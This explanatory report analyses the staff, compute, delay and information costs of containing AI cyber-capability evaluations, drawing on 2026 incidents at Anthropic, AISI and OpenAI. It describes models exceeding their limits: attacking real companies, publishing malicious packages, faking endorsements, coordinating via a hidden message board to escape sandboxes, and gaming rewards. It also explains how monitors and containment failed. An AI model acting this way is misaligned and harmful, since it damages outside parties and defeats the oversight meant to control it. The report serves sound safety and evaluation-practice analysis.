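# What it costs to contain dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

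## What is being contained, and what counts as a cost?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. AI developers and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model's release. Developers also work with third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that build or run tests of their models. Containment is everything that keeps a model under test from affecting systems or people outside the test. Containment became expensive in 2026, after models from several developers broke into real outside systems during cyber tests.

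Not every evaluation needs much containment. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, described several kinds of test: automated assessments, probing by human experts, studies of how much more a model helps a criminal than an internet search does, and tests of AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. It can do much more harm during a test than a model that only answers questions, which can do little.

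### One cyber test

In July 2026, AISI ran a typical agent test on a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics real-world systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agent works alone on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data somewhere on the network. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the same format and calls it "capture the flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model gets a fictional scenario and is told that a secret, the flag, is on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it finds.

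The model runs on servers separate from the simulated network and produces text, some of which amounts to a request to use a tool, such as running a program or opening a file. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, a controlling program outside the test environment reads the request, sends the command into the environment, and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next step. Testers therefore mostly have to contain the effects of those commands.

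One attempt proves little because the same model can take a different path each time, so testers repeat the exercise and count successes. The July exercise compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, 43 of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anything that raises the cost of a single run raises the cost of all of them. Repetition also affects safety, because it gives a rare kind of misbehaviour more chances to appear.

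### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Publicly released models come with safeguards, including filters called classifiers that block dangerous behaviour. AISI has permission from developers to disable them, and did so in July. With the filter on, a tester could not tell whether a failed attempt meant that the model lacked the skill or that the filter had cut it short. Developers need to know the model's underlying skill because they design the safeguards to match it.

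Testing without release safeguards removes one barrier. Anthropic writes that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found in its own 2026 incidents. Some restraint can remain in the model, since safety training is separate from the filters. The models in those incidents kept their safety training, although Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without it. But testers can hardly rely on a model to behave well when nobody yet knows its behaviour well, so the environment has to be the main barrier.

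In a cyber test, the skills that get a model into a simulated network are much the same as those that would get it out of a real enclosure. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Zero Energy is a simulation, so the result does not measure how well a model would do against a particular test enclosure, but it does make a weakly built enclosure hard to justify.

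### The layers of containment

The innermost layer is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model's commands run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine resists a break-out, and what the model can reach over the network. More capable models and higher stakes call for a stronger sandbox. The toolkit offers both containers and virtual machines. Containers are light and quick to start but share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines run their own operating system, and AISI recommends them for high-risk tests.

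Network isolation means blocking connections between the test environment and the internet or other internal systems. A tester can cut every connection, allow only a short list of addresses, or leave the internet open and forbid access only to the organisation's own systems. A sound sandbox does not make up for an open network. In July, AISI's virtual machines worked as intended, but the problem got out through internet access that AISI had deliberately granted.

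Before a run starts, someone can check that the environment is set up as everyone assumes. Anthropic says that validating every possible internet path could have prevented its incidents. AISI is adding a check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, because there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards unintended routes.

Written limits in the prompt, a few sentences telling the model which systems belong to the exercise, are the cheapest layer. Anthropic thinks it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept Claude off the internet in its incidents. The Australian government, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model, and AISI holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. These positions are compatible,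 because a layer that costs almost nothing is worth having even if it sometimes fails, as long as it doesn't replace another layer. But a false prompt can increase the risk, because a model told that it has no internet access has reason to treat any real system it encounters as part of the simulation.

Live monitoring is automated checking of the model's actions during a run that can stop the run and call a person. Reading the logs afterwards can only establish what has already happened. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, that developers rely almost entirely on AI for live monitoring because people cannot read so much data. The US cybersecurity agencies, in voluntary guidance that Johnson describes, advise against relying on AI monitors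 alone and recommend separate protection for the harness (the software around the model), the host machine and the network.

The last item is the people who can stop a run, who need authority as well as a working switch. The US guidance recommends "shut down policies" that settle in advance when a test must go offline, and it recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart. The Australian guidance also recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and giving the agent short-lived credentials that an operator can revoke quickly.

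### Five kinds of cost

Each layer has a cost, but the kind of cost differs. The examples below use an invented laboratory that tests every new model with 200 attempts on one cyber range. All the figures are made up.

| Kind of cost | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | Designing and building the containment | Two engineers spend three months on a gateway that lets through only approved downloads: six engineer-months |
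| Running cost per test | Computing power and services that each test uses up | An attempt costs $50 in computing; a monitoring model adds $5, or $1,000 over 200 attempts |
| Staff time | Recurring human work around each test | One person stays on call for five eight-hour shifts: 40 hours |
| Delay | Value lost because testing, training or release happens later | New checks hold up a release by a week, and the lab loses $3 million in profit |
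| Information lost | What the test can no longer show because it is less realistic | The model succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts on a sealed network, but would have succeeded in 120 with public hacking tools from the internet |

The running cost in the table includes a monitoring overhead of 10 percent. This overhead is the computing power used for monitoring as a share of the computing power being monitored, with both measured here in dollars. Engineers are also staff, so to avoid double counting, hours spent building a system count as engineering and hours spent operating it count as staff time.

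Engineering is also the one cost that organisations can easily share. AISI published its sandboxing tools for anyone to use and helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre adopt them. An evaluator that adopts a shared tool still has to install and configure it, but does not have to develop it.

The cost of delay is easy to overstate. A week of extra checks delays release by a week only if everything else is waiting for them. If the invented laboratory's lawyers need that week anyway, the delay cost is zero, however many hours the engineers worked. Even when the checks do delay release, some customers will buy a week later, so not all of the delayed income is lost. But a short delay may cost a great deal if a competitor releases first.

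Lost information is the hardest to measure. In the example, the laboratory records a success rate of 30 percent when the figure under realistic conditions is 60 percent, and this difference doesn't appear as an expense. The damage comes later, if the laboratory chooses weaker safeguards because of the lower figure. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, which sells cyber tests to AI developers, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers must get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". His company has a financial interest in the question, but AISI gave a similar reason when it said it allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

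*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes the same point more strictly. It lists fifteen dimensions on which a sandboxed test can provide evidence, and it holds that a claim about the model's use in the world can be no stronger than the evidence on the weakest dimension the claim needs. Under that rule, excellent evidence about a sealed network is not enough to support a claim about an open one. A test can therefore do well on the other four counts and still fail to answer the question that prompted it.

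### Which cost?

Even when they count the same kinds of cost, two people can give different figures for the same containment measure and both be right, because one may mean the total cost and the other the additional cost. The total cost is everything a laboratory spends on containment, and the additional cost is the extra spending needed to go from the present level to a higher one. Suppose full containment costs $3 million a year in total. A laboratory that already spends $2 million on parts of it faces an additional cost of $1 million, while one that starts from nothing faces an additional cost of $3 million. A laboratory needs the total cost to draw up a budget and the additional cost to decide whether to tighten containment.

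The cost also depends on when the work happens. Retrofit cost is the cost of adding containment to systems already in use, including any work halted in the meantime. If the invented laboratory designs its download gateway together with its tests, it needs little more than the six engineer-months. Adding the gateway later could also mean adapting 30 existing tests, at a week each, and suspending testing while that is done. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports a halt of this sort, in which the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it strengthened its security.

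Building in every precaution from the start does not necessarily cost less, because some may prove unnecessary or address the wrong danger. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says its mistake was not revisiting that judgement quickly enough.

Gross cost is what containment takes in money, time and information. Net cost subtracts the accidents it prevents. In a simple form,

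net cost = gross cost − (fall in the probability of an accident × cost of an accident).

Suppose containment costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million accident from 10 to 4 percent. It avoids an expected loss of $1.2 million a year, so its net cost is $0.8 million. If the accident would cost $40 million, the same containment avoids an expected loss of $2.4 million, which is more than it costs. Nobody knows these probabilities well for AI tests, so any net figure is less certain than the gross figure.

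The answer also depends on whose losses count. When a model breaks into another company's systems, part of the damage falls on that company. If the laboratory would bear only $5 million of the $20 million, its expected saving from containment falls to $0.3 million. Its net cost is then $1.7 million, more than twice the net cost to everyone together. The cost of work halted after an accident can count either as part of the retrofit cost or as part of the damage that earlier containment would have avoided, but not as both in the same calculation.

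All these figures depend on the precautions a laboratory already has. A laboratory with no monitoring pays more to reach a given standard than one that already has most of it, but it probably gets more safety for its money, because the first precautions tend to remove the easiest failures. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had to extend a familiar method to its cyber ranges, whereas another tester might have to develop one. Estimates also have to start from the precautions actually in place. Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed that certain test machines had no internet access, and an estimate based on that belief would have put the cost of isolating them at zero.

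### Why compare with biology?

Biological laboratories have faced a similar problem for decades. Biosafety levels grade the precautions they must take, from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly pathogens such as the Ebola virus. The level depends on the organism and the work, and each level adds barriers, procedures and training to those of the one below.

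Like AI testers, laboratories that handle pathogens keep something dangerous in order to study it, and rely on layers of equipment, rules and people to contain it. They have done this long enough to have records of construction, running costs and staff hours, and some have gone through accidents and the stricter rules that followed. AI testing has only months of comparable experience. The comparison is weakest on the information lost through containment, because sealing a virus in a cabinet doesn't change it, while cutting a model off from the internet removes tools that a real attacker would have. Biosafety can therefore help with estimates of engineering, running costs, staff time and delay, but offers little guidance on how much realism a test loses.

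## How were evaluations contained before the incidents of 2026?

Until July 2026, a typical cyber evaluation ran inside one sandbox, with few other safeguards if the sandbox failed. Most of the evidence comes from reports that Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI wrote after their own tests had gone wrong, so it shows weaknesses better than it shows average practice. However, AISI describes its own choices, live internet access and disabled filters, as common practice in frontier AI evaluations.

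The models reached real systems in different ways. At Irregular, the outside evaluator, an internet connection was open by mistake, while AISI had opened one deliberately. OpenAI had closed its environment to the internet, but its agents found a way to reach it.

### An open connection that nobody had noticed

Anthropic searched its transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a test, for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. It began on 23 July and found three within a day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems, four times at the same company.

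All six runs used environments that Irregular had built. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

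The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This separation protected Anthropic but not outsiders. The test range had looked low-risk because everything inside it, including the companies, was fictional. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked that the environment was sealed, had no monitor that could intervene during these runs, and had set no limits in the prompt on where the model could look for the flag.

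Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a correctly configured environment had been almost its only protection. That spring it had carried out a large security drive that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but the drive did not cover evaluations, especially those in third-party environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

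Reviewing a random sample of runs is a poor way to find break-ins this rare. If six of 141,006 runs contain a break-in, a 1 percent sample has about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of them. Even a 10 percent sample would miss all six about 53 percent of the time.

Larger searches can also miss records. In July Anthropic relied on AI agents to search its records, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

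Anthropic (2026) then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many non-cyber tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review because they showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

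Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to summon someone could have cut most of them short.

Anthropic later tested whether the missing layers would have worked. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on its reasoning that everything was simulated. Written limits would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

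These results led Anthropic to back away from its July explanation that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. In September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but it still held that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The revision weakens the case for relying on a well-worded prompt but not the case for a sealed network.

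Irregular's mistake also affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, in the same testing environment, had also attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

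Sharing an evaluator saves each lab the work of building its own ranges, but one wrong setting can then expose several labs' models at once.

### An open connection that AISI had chosen

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of AISI's 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. It adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

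AISI gave the agents an open internet connection, but it ran them in virtual machines, which none of them tried to break out of, and set some limits in the prompt. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not specify what the agents could do with their internet access. AISI says it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

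Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs themselves, so AISI had no early warning. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July through general monitoring, when the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. Within about an hour of noticing, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

In some runs, a faulty prompt added to the pressure on the agent by leading it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Some agents exceeded their limits even with correct instructions. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

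AISI admits it was slow to revisit its acceptance of open internet access. That access had become the default on its cyber ranges, so a stronger model could get it without anyone having to justify it again. Reviewing the decision for each new generation of models would presumably have taken some hours of senior staff time, which is little compared with the cost of new infrastructure. Acting on the review would have been harder, since restricting access meant building new controls and perhaps losing some realism.

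### A closed environment with a shared service

OpenAI's environment had more barriers to the internet than the others, but it had the largest breach. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity in the incident came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container and no direct route to the internet. Agents fetched software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted internally, and separate controls restricted outbound traffic.

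The package store was the weak point. It had its own internet access so that it could download software, and many workloads used it with the same credential. OpenAI had meant to isolate separate runs from one another, but agents in different runs used the store to exchange messages. They also found previously unknown flaws in the store that let them reach the internet.

From there they got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at a storage provider that OpenAI does not name. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

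There had been plenty of warnings:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** after the package store had failed under heavy agent activity, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
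- **8 July:** agents were back on the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen forbidden internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Part of the problem was that the leaders responsible for the July response did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in use in May. They repaired a service that the tests had damaged and restarted those tests.

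OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that using the software and standing instructions from the public version of ChatGPT can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold in these tests. Both results come from tests run after the break-in, when OpenAI knew what to look for, so they probably somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work.

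ExploitGym also contained tasks that may have no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

### What the omissions saved

These organisations already had much of the missing technology. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, AISI had finer network controls on its other evaluations, and Anthropic monitored some tests live. By not applying these tools to more evaluations, they mainly saved the cost of extending them rather than the cost of inventing them. The savings in the table are inferences from the work each layer requires.

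| Missing layer | Where | What leaving it out saved |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the network is really closed | Anthropic and Irregular | Staff hours before each evaluation |
| Live monitoring built for evaluations | Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI | Computing power on every run, and people on call |
| Restricted internet access | AISI | Engineering and upkeep, and some realism |
| Clear written limits on internet use | Anthropic, AISI | A few sentences in a prompt |
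| Check that every task has a permitted solution | AISI, OpenAI | Expert time for each task |
| Independent barriers around shared services | OpenAI | Engineering, and easier access to software packages |

This history is not a record of decisions to save money. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the connection was closed, so neither had left it open to save money. OpenAI and AISI did make a trade-off: OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time, and AISI wanted a test that resembled a real attack. But some of the missing layers were so cheap that old assumptions about what a model would do in a test explain their absence better than cost does.

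The labs did pay for the omissions later, through paused tests and redirected staff.

### How often did it happen?

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figures give 10 in 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two rates measure different things.

The largest difference is that every AISI agent had internet access, while Anthropic's pool consisted of runs in which Claude could have obtained it. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations use environments with no connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had been online, the rate among those would have been 0.6 percent. With only 100 online, it would have been 6 percent, close to AISI's rate.

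The organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, including failed attempts and, in one case, registering accounts with outside services. AISI's count would probably be lower under Anthropic's narrower definition.

AISI and Anthropic also chose their runs differently. AISI's 122 runs come from the one exercise in which it had noticed a problem, while Anthropic searched many evaluations, most of them uneventful. Including AISI's earlier tests would lower its rate unless they contained similar behaviour, which AISI is now checking for.

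The overall figure might also have been much lower if the exercise had included fewer Mythos 5 runs. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must belong to Mythos 5. That is 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 (3 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

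The rate in Anthropic's wider search depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the search had found one more incident, because the new total included vast numbers of transcripts from work unrelated to hacking. Dividing seven by 141,006 would not give a valid rate either, since the fourth incident came from transcripts outside that pool.

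A rate per run describes OpenAI's case even less well. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI, found that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, then 0.8 to 3.5 percent of the agents took part. But the agents recruited and instructed one another, so the 700 count as one large incident rather than 700 separate failures.

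How much containment is worth to a laboratory depends heavily on which incident rate it uses. The hypothetical laboratory that makes 200 attempts with each new model would expect 0.009 incident runs per model at Anthropic's rate and about 16 at AISI's. AISI's rate is the better guide for a capable agent with open internet access and no live monitor, while Anthropic's is better for a large testing programme in which most environments are actually sealed.

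## How much time and staff did tighter containment take in 2026?

The incidents of July 2026 halted work at each organisation for weeks. AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations for about nine weeks, and Anthropic stopped outside testers from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models for up to five and a half weeks. OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice, for two weeks in the summer and for between six days and four weeks in the autumn. Staff figures are much scarcer. The clearest is for Anthropic, where about 150 engineers worked on a security drive that began in April, more than three months before the company knew of any incident.

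Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The model practises in RL environments, which each combine a task, the tools for it and a way of scoring the result. A model that practises hacking there could escape through the same gaps as a model under evaluation, so a lab that finds a gap in either training or evaluation has reason to stop the other too.

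| Who and when | What stopped | For how long | What changed | What stayed paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Runs of frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters | Varied by workload | Stronger sandboxes and network isolation | Many workloads involving Astra or cyber tasks, as of 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring | The largest planned RL run, as of 18 August |
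| OpenAI, from 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Six days to four weeks | Offline environments, attacks by its own models on the barriers | The model that escaped will not resume training |
| Anthropic, from late July | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | At most five and a half weeks | New rules for outside testers | None reported |
| Anthropic, from late July | Internal cyber evaluations of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Live blocking of escapes, stronger isolation | None reported |
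| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Live blocking adapted for training | Some high-risk environments, as of 31 August |
| AISI, from 28 July | Highest-risk cyber evaluations | About nine weeks | Live monitoring, redesigned tests | Open internet access |

### OpenAI's summer pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

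OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more runs. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

Some of the engineering addressed the shared package store through which the agents had gotten out in July. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing access rights. It redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet. It began moving workloads to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

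OpenAI says that tightening containment "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, head count or number of lost days, and the statement covers training environments as well as evaluation environments. OpenAI also had some incentive to make the cost sound large. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development" while the industry was under pressure to slow down.

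Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. Part of that commitment is permanent. When the new monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

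### OpenAI's September pause

The summer's containment work did not prevent a breach on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff needed about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

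On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI was therefore upgrading its safeguards for the second time in about two months.

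This pause lasted at least six days and at most 28, counting from the announcement, or 11 to 33 days counting from the escape. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), on the French site Le Recul, still described the work as suspended on 1 October, with no restart date. On 23 October OpenAI said that it had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

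By then OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes an "offline world" for its models and a large programme in which its strongest models attacked the new barriers. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Such an exercise is meant to find weaknesses before a real run, but each one found also means more engineering before work can restart.

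Besides the lost days, OpenAI wasted at least some of the computing power it had already used on the model involved in the escape, because it decided not to resume that model's training and planned a fresh run instead. Preparation for each run may also take longer from now on. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run.

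However, the September pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing products. Le Recul reports that four days after suspending work, the company released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. That model had presumably finished the training it needed, so the pause hardly delayed its release. Any delay will affect later models.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal cyber evaluations. It has not published a start date, but the pause is very unlikely to have begun before 23 July, when the company started searching its records for incidents. The external evaluations were running again by 31 August, so they were paused for 39 days at most.

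During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models try to break the virtual machines. A review of recent internal evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in on an outside system. Testing resumed before these were all fixed, and Anthropic was still working on them at the end of August.

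RL training took longer to restore. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a second version of the classifier for them. A monitor is harder to use in training than in testing because, if blocked attempts earn a model less reward, training can favour attempts that the monitor does not detect. Anthropic had to account for this in its design. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier.

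Part of the staff cost fell on other organisations. Anthropic asked every outside body that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

- They should check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
- They should confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- They should have the model under test inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to break out, under close human supervision and preferably inside another sandbox.

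If these checks took two staff days per test, an evaluator with 20 cyber tests would spend 40 staff days on them, none of which would appear in Anthropic's accounts. The day counts are invented, but evaluators are usually much smaller than the developers they serve, so the same number of hours takes up a larger share of their staff time.

### AISI's nine weeks

On 28 July, the day it discovered the problem, AISI disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Staff using those models for unrelated work presumably lost access too.

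AISI then kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations paused until it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, 65 days after the incident, it announced that it had completed this first phase of changes and could resume most evaluations that week. Some testing seems to have continued in the meantime, since on 28 September AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks.

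AISI says it committed multiple teams to the work and had support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, but it has given no numbers. As an illustration, three teams of five people working half time for nine weeks would come to about 68 person-weeks, or twice that if they worked full time. This suggests that the repair could easily have taken more than a year of one person's work, while the institute also had to keep its other research going.

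AISI resumed testing without the open internet access that its agents had in July, and as of late October it had not announced a return to open access on its blog. The cyber tests had resumed by 2 December, when *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported new results from the Zero Energy range.

For a public tester, delay mostly means learning about a model late, perhaps after it is already on sale. Containment was one cause of such delay in 2026, and a request from the US government was another. The government had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and it reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A count of models that AISI tested late or not at all would therefore mix the effects of its own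 pause with those of the US request.

### The work Anthropic had already done in the spring

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff came before the incidents. In early April, its security team started a company-wide effort to harden defences, because Mythos had become a model worth stealing and the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

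If all 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, the drive took 300 to 450 engineer-months, or 25 to 38 years of one person's work. Some probably returned sooner, which would lower the figure, but an unstated number of researchers also took part, which would raise it. An unknown part of the time went to reliability and privacy, which have little to do with containing a model.

In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about four weeks. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn the reward without doing the task. In a fraction of runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, the company rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 percent of its environments,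 which it restored only after repairing them. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards.

The freeze stopped changes to the training environments, which is a smaller interruption than stopping training. It was quality control, and Anthropic would have had reason to do it even if every sandbox had been perfect. Better environments may also reduce how often containment is needed, but the cost of improving them is a training cost. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

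### What the investigations took

Investigating an incident also takes staff time and computing power. METR's visit to OpenAI took 18 researcher-days on site, not counting any writing. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude closely reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. That step would cost $920,000 if each review cost 10 cents, or $9.2 million if each cost a dollar. The actual cost depends heavily on how much of each transcript Claude had to read, because transcripts of long agent runs can be very large.

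Anthropic's reruns of parts of the incidents took more computing again. OpenAI's August announcement put no price on its own investigation.

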